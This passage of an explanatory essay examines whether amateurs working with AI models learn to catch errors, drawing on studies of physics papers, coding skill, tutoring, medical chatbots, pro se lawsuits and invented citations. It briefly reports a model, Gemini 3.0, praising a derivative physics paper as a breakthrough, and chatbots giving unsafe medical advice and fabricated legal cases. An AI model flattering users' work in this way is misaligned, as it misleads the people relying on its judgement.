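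Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist and colleague of Hsu's, criticised it in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025). He pointed out that Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had largely answered the question in 1990, when they showed that nonlinear changes would let people send signals faster than light. At first he assumed that the mathematics was sound and the paper merely unnecessary. On 7 December he added a more serious objection, that the condition actually detects nonlocal theories, in which an event in one place acts directly on something far away. It would miss a theory that is nonlinear but local, and it catches a theory that is both nonlinear and nonlocal only because of the nonlocality.

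Hsu replied in the comments that a recent model by Kaplan and Rajendran is supposed to escape the 1990 argument but fails the new condition, "perhaps" because the condition is more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He also thought the question was worth revisiting from the standpoint of quantum field theory, since physicists still propose such models. His reply defends the choice of topic better than it answers the objection. If the condition responds to nonlocality, one model's failure doesn't show that the condition can detect nonlinearity.

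Journal reviewers had passed the paper, and Oppenheim needed a second look to find what he considers its main fault. He also tried it on two AI models. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out unprompted that the paper contributed nothing new. Neither caught that the condition tested for the wrong thing. These models are also a year old, but this kind of error is hard to catch because every line of algebra can be correct while the result answers a different question.

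Brandon Yates, a composer for the animated series *Death Battle*, had no formal training in physics when he published a paper on general relativity in June 2026. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes how he watched online lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson in January, then built a computer algebra program to explore the rules for joining two regions of spacetime along a thin shell. By March he had a result he thought was new. He spent a few weeks trying to understand it and a couple more searching the literature and deciding whether to submit it. The *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* accepted the paper after its reviewers asked only for changes to the presentation.

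The day after publication, a physicist who would not give Retraction Watch his full name wrote to the journal. He argued that a professional musician had probably produced such technical work through "an aggressive, AI-assisted workflow". In the parts of the complaint that Retraction Watch quotes, he does not identify a mistake in the paper.

Yates says he used AI for academic phrasing, typesetting and help preparing a program that verified the results, and that the mathematical claims don't depend on its output. Nobody has shown that AI did more. Francesco Bajardi, an executive editor of the journal, said its review had found no evidence of improper use but could not rule it out, and called Yates's lack of background and affiliation "clearly suspicious". The journal has stopped investigating. Poisson also saw no sign of major AI involvement. He described the paper as a straightforward exercise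 with "no particular interest nor novelty", and found nothing objectionable in it.

Two papers are too few to show that amateurs do better than professors, but the type of question probably mattered a great deal. Yates applied established rules to a narrow case, where a computer can confirm the algebra exactly, although his verification program was not fully independent because an AI had helped with it. Hsu's paper proposed a new condition, and a computer could have confirmed every step of its derivation without revealing what the condition detected. Poisson thinks Yates's mistake was believing that the result was new, which an algebra program can't check.

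### Whether professional theorists get feedback

Some physicists would say that the surveyor's position is not so different from theirs. In *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform* (Hunter, 2025), the physicist and YouTube presenter Sabine Hossenfelder calls much research in the foundations of physics "more or less nonsense". She says theorists invent a particle that nobody has a reason to expect, adjust the parameters until the model more or less works, and submit it to a journal that will almost certainly accept it. In *Theoretical Physics Slop* (Woit, 2025), Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, goes further and argues that the field has no mechanism for recognising and suppressing worthless papers. He complains that Harvard was celebrating 25 years of a theory of extra dimensions that he had thought long dead, and he expects AI to bury the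 field.

If they are right, an amateur who relies on an expert's judgement of such a theory may be relying on little more than a community's taste. Experts could still find mistakes in the calculations. But outcomes would have done no more to correct their opinion of whether the theory describes nature than to correct the long-term forecasts of Tetlock's political specialists.

Von Hippel suggests a reply in a 4gravitons post, although he was writing about a result in mathematics. He explains that most searches in physics end in a bound. They find no new particle or departure from general relativity, and so exclude another range of possibilities. These results seldom make the news, but they are feedback. Suppose a theorist thinks that a new particle has an even chance of existing and that, if it does, its mass is equally likely to lie in any of ten ranges. An experiment searches eight of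 those ranges, where it would certainly have detected the particle, and finds nothing. The chance of that result is 1 if the particle doesn't exist and 0.2 if it does, so the theorist's belief should fall from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

Hossenfelder complains that theorists instead move the particle into the two remaining ranges and carry on as before. They can ignore the evidence from the bound, much as the students in the bat-and-ball puzzle didn't add up the prices when they could have. Bounds also do little to test theories whose effects all lie near the Planck energy, because no experiment has searched any of the ten ranges.

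Woit's claim that no mechanism exists is too strong for errors of reasoning. Oppenheim found the error in Hsu's paper within days of its announcement and said so publicly. But he did this voluntarily, after publication, and the paper had attracted attention only because of the AI. A dull paper with the same mistake might have gone unread, and journals with overloaded reviewers will receive many more papers like that. Hossenfelder, commenting under Woit's post, thought "nonsense" was too harsh for Hsu's paper. She hopes that a flood of machine-made theories will be so obviously absurd that journals finally refuse to print them. Woit doubts that reviewers who couldn't tell good work from bad before will learn to do so now.

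A professional who proposes a new law of gravity will normally have checked what it predicts for Mercury's orbit, and any colleague who doubts the answer can repeat the calculation. The surveyor might overlook this difference and conclude that his own law deserves the same hearing as a professional's untested theory, because neither has faced an experiment designed to test it.

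## Whether working with AI teaches people to see errors

A physicist tests a new law of gravity against Mercury's orbit out of habit, acquired through training. The surveyor might hope to pick up such habits from the model, which can list the usual tests and explain any of them. To see whether people learn this way, researchers in several recent experiments let people work with AI for a while, then took it away and tested what they could do alone.

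### Programmers who met fewer errors

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several jobs at once. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. A random half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

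According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find what is wrong with a piece of code, and an amateur would need that ability to catch a model's mistakes.

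Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and think the difference came largely from the number of errors people ran into, which was typically three without AI and one with it. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write the word "await" before certain instructions, or the program never carries them out. Someone who forgets it gets a warning and has to find out what the word does. The assistant usually put it in the right place, so its users could finish the task without learning why it was there. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised only access to AI, so it can't establish that running into fewer errors caused the difference.

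The programmers with AI used it in six ways, with very different results:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
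| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix or confirm their code scored lowest and took the longest. Many vibe coders without a programming background also work this way. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the two who scored 86 percent might have done well with any method.

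The experiment used a chat assistant from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require even less of the user. When the salon owner's app double-booked a stylist, she at least learned that a rule for accepting bookings can be wrong. An agent that tests the app before she opens it will often fix such a fault without her knowing, so she will have a better app but learn less about how apps go wrong.

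### Good practice scores and poor exam results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial that found a similar loss in school mathematics. It involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, others with a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of solutions, and a third group without AI.

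During practice, the ordinary chat raised scores by 48 percent and the hinting tutor by 127 percent, according to the abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* posted on Downes.ca. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chat scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The hinting tutor largely prevented this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against reading that as a gain. The hinting tutor's students had more than doubled their practice scores, yet they showed no clear improvement in what they could do alone. A student who judged the three methods by practice scores would have ranked working without AI last.

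In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. This gap may be too high, because more of the students with AI admitted breaking the test's rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gap by almost half. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gap was 3.9 points, which is less certain (p = 0.068).

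The two trials used AI for different work. In the Turkish classrooms, it solved the kind of problem that would be on the exam, so students who let it solve them missed the practice. The undergraduates answered questions about a topic, and those with AI spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. In the chat logs, 61 percent of the AI users had worked with the model, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9 percent had it do the work for them. That 9 percent first handed in excellent essays, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never used it. This group was very small, and its members had chosen to work that way.

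Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, encouraging students to use AI for explanations or to do more of the work themselves raised later test scores. Across 14 other trials of AI in learning, the average effect was positive, about a fifth of a standard deviation. AI therefore doesn't generally stop people from learning, but what they learn seems to depend on whether they still do the part of the work that teaches the skill.

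Prior knowledge may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. A senior lawyer can compare the AI's draft with one she might have written and notice what is better, but an amateur has no such draft in mind. Even so, expertise does not guarantee improvement. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) mentions experienced endoscopists who, after months of working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

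An exam without AI is still relevant to people who will always have AI, because they need the skills it tests to catch the model's errors. If the model's answer is right, they lose little by being unable to produce it themselves. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton of a worry that people who rely too heavily on these tools won't build the skills they need to use them effectively.

### How many did you get right?

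It also matters whether people know when they lack a skill, because those who know can ask for help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. A large earlier sample without AI solved an average of 9.45.

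Much of this may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. People guessed that it would solve 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Anyone who expected 17.7 correct answers from it and copied them all would naturally estimate their own score at about 17.7. Most people seem to have worked roughly this way. Fifty-nine percent described relying heavily on the AI, and Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely prompted it more than once per problem.

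If that is right, the size of the error depends on the model. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20 problems, so the same estimate of 16.5 would be too low. People would be well calibrated, or even underconfident, without having learned any logic.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people to rate how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 100, which measures whether they see errors more directly than the total score does. The ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher rating about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The ratings would therefore have been only a weak guide to which answers to recheck.

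People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly were slightly worse at estimating their scores. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem. According to Aalto University's account of both experiments, people consistently overestimated their scores.

But people don't overestimate themselves in every experiment with AI. A week after their session, Contractor and Reyes's students took the second test and guessed that they had answered about 37 percent of the questions correctly, when the true figure was 51 percent. Those who had been allowed to use AI were no more confident than the rest. One reason may be that they had just taken the test alone and noticed when they were guessing. People working on the law school problems had much less of that experience, because they could always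 get an answer with reasons from the AI.

### How a finished page turns into confidence

These findings suggest how working with AI can raise confidence without raising skill. Suppose the surveyor tries to work out the pressure of his dark energy without an AI model. He writes down the density and gets stuck, because he doesn't know which equation connects the two. Being stuck is unpleasant, but he learns from it that he is missing something, and he might look in a textbook.

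A model supplies the missing line in seconds, and it makes sense when the surveyor reads it. Following an explanation is much easier than producing one, but the two can feel alike. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how, for other users, quick, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally make people monitor their own thinking. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) connects this false sense of understanding to older research on learning, in which people grew overconfident about material that felt fluent and preferred comfortable study methods that did not work.

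After a month of working with AI, an amateur might have 20 pages of derivations and judge his understanding by them. This used to be sensible. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that when people work without tools, their output closely tracks their competence. With AI, a novice can produce the same output as an expert, because part of the competence is in the system.

Finishing a derivation can stop being evidence of understanding when AI helps, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt a derivation, and 20 of them understand the physics. Without AI, 18 of those 20 finish, and so do eight of the other 80, by luck or by copying a similar case. So 18 of the 26 who finish, or 69 percent, understand the physics. With AI, all 100 finish, and only 20 percent of them understand it. An amateur who finishes with AI but treats finishing as the same evidence it was before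 AI will be 69 percent sure that he understands the physics, when he should be 20 percent sure.

A check can correct this only if it tests what the person understands. If the surveyor closed the chat and tried to repeat the derivation on blank paper, he would soon find out which steps he could not explain. The salon owner's calendar tests only the app, so she can see that her bookings work and still wrongly think that she now knows something about software. This may matter little until the booking app's success persuades her to build one that stores her customers' card details.

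The experiments support the individual steps of this account better than the whole, because none of them followed people from the first fluent answer to a settled belief that they understood the subject. Shen and Tamkin's experiment also shows that people can notice when they have learned less. Programmers with AI reported learning less than the others did, and some regretted having been "lazy". But they filled in that questionnaire after a quiz, when they had just seen what they didn't know.

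### Beginners with feedback and experts with a clock

People can become overconfident without AI, even when they get excellent feedback. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), the psychologists Sanchez and Dunning had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The learners found out after every case whether they had been right, according to *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), Hot Air's reprint of an essay Dunning co-wrote. They began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence far exceeded their accuracy because they had built elaborate theories on very little evidence. Further cases contradicted parts of those theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while people went on learning.

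Feedback therefore didn't prevent the surge in confidence, which leveled off only after many more cases. The salon owner is probably most at risk after her first few repairs, when she has seen enough to form a theory of how apps break but not enough to find the exceptions. She will at least see more cases, whereas the surveyor has one theory and gets no results that could temper his confidence.

The same pattern may last for years outside the laboratory. *Overconfidence among beginners* also reports that people's ratings of their own financial knowledge rise sharply in early adulthood, while their actual knowledge rises slowly and steadily. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because it compares people of different ages.

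Experienced people can misjudge their work with AI too, even when they can test what they produce. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial between February and June 2025 (reviewed in METR 2026). Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. As Contractor and Reyes summarise it, the developers predicted that AI would make them 24 percent faster and believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. It had actually made them 19 percent slower, with an uncertainty range from 2 to 39 percent.

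The developers could see whether each program worked and how long it had taken, but not how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, the hiring manager never saw the applicants he rejected do the job. The developers' mistake was about speed, so it is little evidence of whether developers overlook faults in AI-written code, but it is another example of uneven expertise.

The slowdown itself is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers were about 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4 percent faster. Both uncertainty ranges include a slowdown of up to 9 percent, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI,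 and those were the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

It is not known whether people have become better at judging AI's effect on their work. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group surveyed. METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, seeing the mistake measured once made them more cautious than daily use had made other people. But the survey didn't time anyone's work, so the staff may just as well have been too cautious.

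### What exams with answer keys leave out

Researchers could measure overconfidence in these experiments because they had the correct answers. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, could calculate that people were 3.5 points too confident on 20 problems. Nobody can mark amateurs' theories of quantum gravity in the same way, so researchers can only infer how overconfident those amateurs are.

Amateurs with a theory may be more or less overconfident than people who spend 40 minutes on logic problems. They get no corrections and have months to grow attached to the theory, which suggests they will be more overconfident. But many people who would happily guess their score on a logic test know that quantum gravity is hard and would not trust themselves on it at all. Those who go on to write a theory are probably among the more confident. A survey could measure how sure they are, but physicists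 would have to judge how sure they ought to be.

The experiments were also short. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, and they note that people build skills over months or years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, analysing millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that AI cut the time students spent on mathematics problems and reduced what they learned from them. But these students had exercises to get through, and an amateur who studies cosmology for pleasure may have more reason to understand what he reads.

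None of these experiments tested whether people get better at noticing a model's mistakes after working with it for a year. Researchers could plant errors in a model's answers and compare how many long-term users and newcomers catch. This would be easy to run where the answers can be checked. For questions like the surveyor's, researchers could plant only errors that physicists already recognise, such as a wrong w.

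### When a model can teach

AI can also explain, set exercises and correct them, and there is now good evidence that this works. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for entry to American graduate schools. Each person took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about equally well. The AI tutors were ordinary models with simple instructions, and some were small and cheap.

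*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a similar success in university physics, where students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. So the surveyor's subject is not in itself an obstacle, and a model could teach him a great deal of cosmology.

In all these successes, the material was settled, so the models had learned it from reliable sources and their explanations were usually right. The learners had come to learn, and they had to answer questions themselves. Afterwards, somebody else marked a test that the tutor had not seen. In StudentBench, the AI tutors also wrote practice problems with answer keys, which were less dependable. Students disputed about 11 percent of the answers they got from one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, in the mathematical section. Some of those students were surely wrong,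 but a learner who has only the tutor's key can't tell which.

The surveyor could reproduce most of these conditions for his theory of dark energy. He could ask the model to teach him how different kinds of energy thin out as the universe expands, then work through the exercises in a cosmology textbook that includes the answers. After a few evenings he would be able to calculate w for matter and for light. He might then do the same calculation for his own formula, get 0, and recognise the value for matter. He could thus find the error he had missed during a year of developing the theory with the same model.

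Working with AI can teach an amateur physicist to see errors that break a written rule. A model can teach him general relativity, quantum mechanics and the tests that a theory of gravity has to pass. It can't give him practice at telling a promising theory of quantum gravity from a hopeless one, because no textbook has the answers. He could learn how physicists argue about it, but he would still be relying on their judgement or the model's.

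The amateur would also have to want to learn. Maier and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to do more of the work themselves. They had 704 people practise fractions, some without AI and the others with an assistant that offered guidance and gave a complete answer only on request. Some people could earn ten points for a correct answer without much help but only one point if they had requested the solution, which made no detectable difference. Others saw a message between exercises showing how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on the test by about half.

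Those people knew they were there to practise fractions, but the surveyor believes he has a theory to finish. Given the choice, he will probably have the model put an equation into the paper rather than explain it to him.

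## Checks that come late or from other people

Much of what amateurs do with AI models falls between a faulty app and a wrong theory of quantum gravity in how quickly errors show up. The app can fail on its first evening, and the theory may never be shown to be wrong. A diagnosis, a lawsuit or a research paper is usually checked eventually, but the result may take months and often depends on whether another person is willing to look.

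### One headache, two descriptions

The salon owner might wake with a violent headache and ask a model whether to worry. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a study in which Andrew Bean and colleagues at the university tested how well such conversations go. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and nearly 1,300 people had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use one of three chatbots. The control group could use anything else, and most chose a search engine.

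When researchers gave the ten scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they recommended the right action more than 56 percent of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. The control group, who had a search engine, identified the condition in over 40 percent of cases and chose the right action no less often than the chatbot users.

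Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it correctly advised them to get help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Sudden onset is a warning sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor would have asked about it. Like the surveyor with w, the second participant didn't know which fact mattered.

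Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis, and many got a mixture of good and bad suggestions that they couldn't tell apart. More medical knowledge would not have solved these problems. Better questions might have, and current models may ask more of them than the study's three models from 2024. The participants had to imagine their symptoms, whereas a real patient knows how fast the pain came on, even if they don't think to mention it.

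### What a recovery proves

Bean and colleagues could count the mistakes because doctors had written the scenarios and knew the answers. A patient at home has to judge the advice by what happens next, and most minor illnesses go away whatever the patient does.

Suppose that 90 percent of people with a certain infection recover within a week if they get good advice, and 85 percent do if they get useless advice. A recovery then multiplies the odds that the advice was good by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who was 50 percent sure the advice was good should now be about 51 percent sure. Failure to recover within the week is slightly more informative, but it lowers the figure only to 40 percent, because one in ten people who get good advice don't recover in that time either. People also tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so they would often improve soon afterwards even if the model's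 advice were useless.

Few people have reason to complain about careless medical advice when most people with the same symptom don't have a dangerous condition. A model might tell 1,000 people with a terrible headache to rest in a dark room without asking how the headache started. If ten of them have a brain bleed, the other 990 will recover and may trust the model more next time. All 1,000 got the same careless advice, but only the ten with a bleed can discover that it was careless, and some of them will die before they do.

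Doctors can't learn much from one patient's recovery either, so medicine compares groups, as the Oxford trial did. People with chatbots named the condition slightly less often than people without them, a difference that no participant could have noticed and that took a large trial to show. The results appeared more than a year after the newest of the three models had come out, too late to help patients who had followed bad advice in the meantime.

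### An opponent who looks for mistakes

A lawsuit brings in someone with a strong reason to find errors. If the surveyor sues his former employer over his pension, the employer's lawyers will read his complaint to defeat it, and a judge will decide who is right. Neither the lawyers nor the judge took part in his conversations with the model, so his complaint will get the independent check that his theory of dark energy never got.

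More civil cases in American federal courts now involve someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share was about 11 percent for nearly two decades but reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 financial year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds a similar rise, from 22,234 to 41,377, in the 89 districts it covers.

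The growth was mostly in disputes where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases. There was hardly any in complex fields such as patents. This pattern fits AI being the cause, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it, because everyone got the new models at the same time, so there is no comparison group. They also ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026.

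Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked at how such complaints fare. The study classed a complaint as probably AI-assisted if it had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI models. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. People without lawyers won three of the 47 flagged cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side and 28 of the 333 unflagged ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

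The extra citations therefore don't seem to have helped, though this doesn't show that AI made the arguments worse. It may have encouraged people to bring weak claims that they would once have dropped because they couldn't write the complaint. The flag also measures only style, and many of the cases were still open when the study ended.

The surveyor would learn little from a loss about whether his argument was sound. If a sound argument by someone without a lawyer wins 20 percent of the time and an unsound one wins 5 percent, a loss multiplies the odds that his argument was sound by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If he was 50 percent confident before the ruling, his confidence should fall only to 46 percent. He can learn much more from the judge's written reasons, provided that he understands them and doesn't use the model to explain them away.

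### Fake cases and bad arguments

The best-known errors in AI-written legal documents are citations of cases that never happened. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about these citations. It contained 1,455 cases in May and 2,334 in November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The law firm DK Law reports in *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* that three in five cases come from people without lawyers.

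An invented case is easy to expose because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up and find that it isn't there. One of the earliest examples in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Their opponents looked for the decisions elsewhere, and both they and the court questioned the citations. The lawyers had checked with ChatGPT itself, and they responded by submitting copies of the decisions that it had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

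The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models, and he doesn't think there were ever that many cases. People without lawyers bring around 10,000 cases a quarter in American federal courts alone, and the database covers the whole world. However, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court made more than a passing reference to the matter, so the total leaves out fake cases that nobody looked up or that a busy judge ignored.

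The decline also doesn't show that the arguments have improved. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes wholly invented cases as the easiest to catch. If the surveyor cites a real decision that contradicts what he claims, a search will confirm only that the decision exists, so somebody still has to read it. National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom* makes the same point about lawyers, who may verify a citation without knowing whether the case supports them.

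*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Delaware lawyer recently removed the quotation marks from some invented quotations in a brief but kept the false statements about the law. The invented quotations were the easiest part for a reader to prove false. Without the quotation marks, the same claims looked like an ordinary summary, and an opponent would have had to know the law to object.

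Someone who makes a bad argument in court may face no consequence beyond losing. A fake citation can also bring a penalty, though courts vary. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counts at least 13 New York cases with false material in a year, six of them involving people without lawyers, and reports that judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers. Of the three state appeal courts covered in Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026), one dismissed the case, another ordered the person to pay thousands of dollars towards the other side's legal fees, and the third gave a warning.

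An error burdens other people even when someone catches it. The opponent has to pay a lawyer to answer a bad argument, and the court has to deal with each document. Shah and Levy found that by spring 2025, the average case involving someone without a lawyer produced 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more such cases, the total number of these entries per court was 158 percent higher.

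Some legal documents go unchallenged for decades. Suppose the surveyor, who lives in England, has a model draft a will that leaves his house to his daughter, and she witnesses his signature. Under English law a gift to a witness is normally void. A current model would probably warn him if he said who the witness was going to be, but he may not realize he should mention it. The mistake will be discovered after his death, when his daughter loses the gift and he can't sign a new will.

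### An audit of 111 million references

Research papers contain invented citations too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a systematic audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

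The researchers used a computer to check the title in each reference against large databases of published work, then looked up any unmatched titles in Google Scholar. A title with no match might still be real, since authors misspell titles and databases have gaps. But the share of unmatched titles was fairly steady before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers counted only the increase above that level. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of references in three of the collections and 1.9 percent in SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

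The invented citations were mostly spread across many papers, with a few in each. Papers with mostly fake references remained rare, which suggests that authors had accepted a model's suggestions without looking each one up. The authors responsible had published less than others in their field. About half of the invented citations in SSRN were in papers whose last-named author had no earlier publications. The audit can't show how many of these people were amateurs rather than students starting their careers.

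The existing safeguards missed most of the fake references. ArXiv's moderators, who screen submissions but don't routinely audit the references, let through an estimated 78.8 percent of the fakes. When papers on bioRxiv later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of their fake references were still there. The authors and reviewers could have looked up each one in a minute or two, but they didn't.

The figures stop in August 2025, when the rate was still climbing. Newer models invent fewer sources, and the decline in court cases suggests that the rate in research may also have fallen. But nobody has repeated the audit on papers from 2026.

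Researchers could run this check on millions of papers because a computer can look up each cited title in an index. Arguments can't be looked up this way, so to find the fault in the surveyor's theory of dark energy, somebody has to realise that the Friedmann equation applies to it and then work out w. Checking his references against every database would show only that they were all genuine. Zhao and colleagues say that real papers cited for claims they don't make are a more common problem than invented papers, and that reliable methods for detecting these miscitations are still under development.

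Even Google Scholar is becoming less dependable, because more and more of its entries are created from citations in other papers, whether or not anyone can find the cited work. The audit accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it consistently, so an invented paper could pass if enough authors copied the citation from one another.

### Good prose as a sign of good work

Reviewers can't examine every paper in full, so they have always used shortcuts. One was the quality of the writing, because anyone who could explain a difficult result in precise technical language had probably spent years studying the subject.

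Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still works. They analysed 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between 2018 and June 2024, and used the wording of the abstracts to estimate which ones an AI model had helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. For papers from 2023 onwards, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

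More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex sentences aren't the same as good writing, and the study can't show that AI caused the change, because authors with weak results may have relied on AI more heavily. Whatever the cause, impressive language no longer helps a hurried reviewer identify a good paper.

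The old shortcut was also unfair to people with good results and poor English. After researchers began using AI to write, they posted between 36 and 60 percent more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the archive. The increase was as high as 89 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of them probably had sound work they had struggled to write up. Amateurs with sound ideas benefit in the same way, but so do amateurs with bad ones, and the two groups' papers now look alike.

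### Forty hours a month

More papers also mean less time for each. Suppose that a small group of physicists sets aside 40 hours a month for theories from strangers. They glance at each for five minutes and then spend two hours on each of those they choose to read properly. With n submissions, the number they can read is

(40 − n/12) / 2

because n glances of five minutes take n/12 hours.

| Submissions a month | Hours spent glancing | Papers read properly | Share read |
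|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 19 | 95% |
| 60 | 5 | 17 | 28% |
| 240 | 20 | 10 | 4% |
| 480 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The physicists work just as hard in every row. As submissions rise, each author's chance of a proper reading falls, because more submissions compete for the physicists' time and glancing at each one leaves less time for reading. Curl's maintainers lost whole working days this way to reports of flaws that didn't exist.

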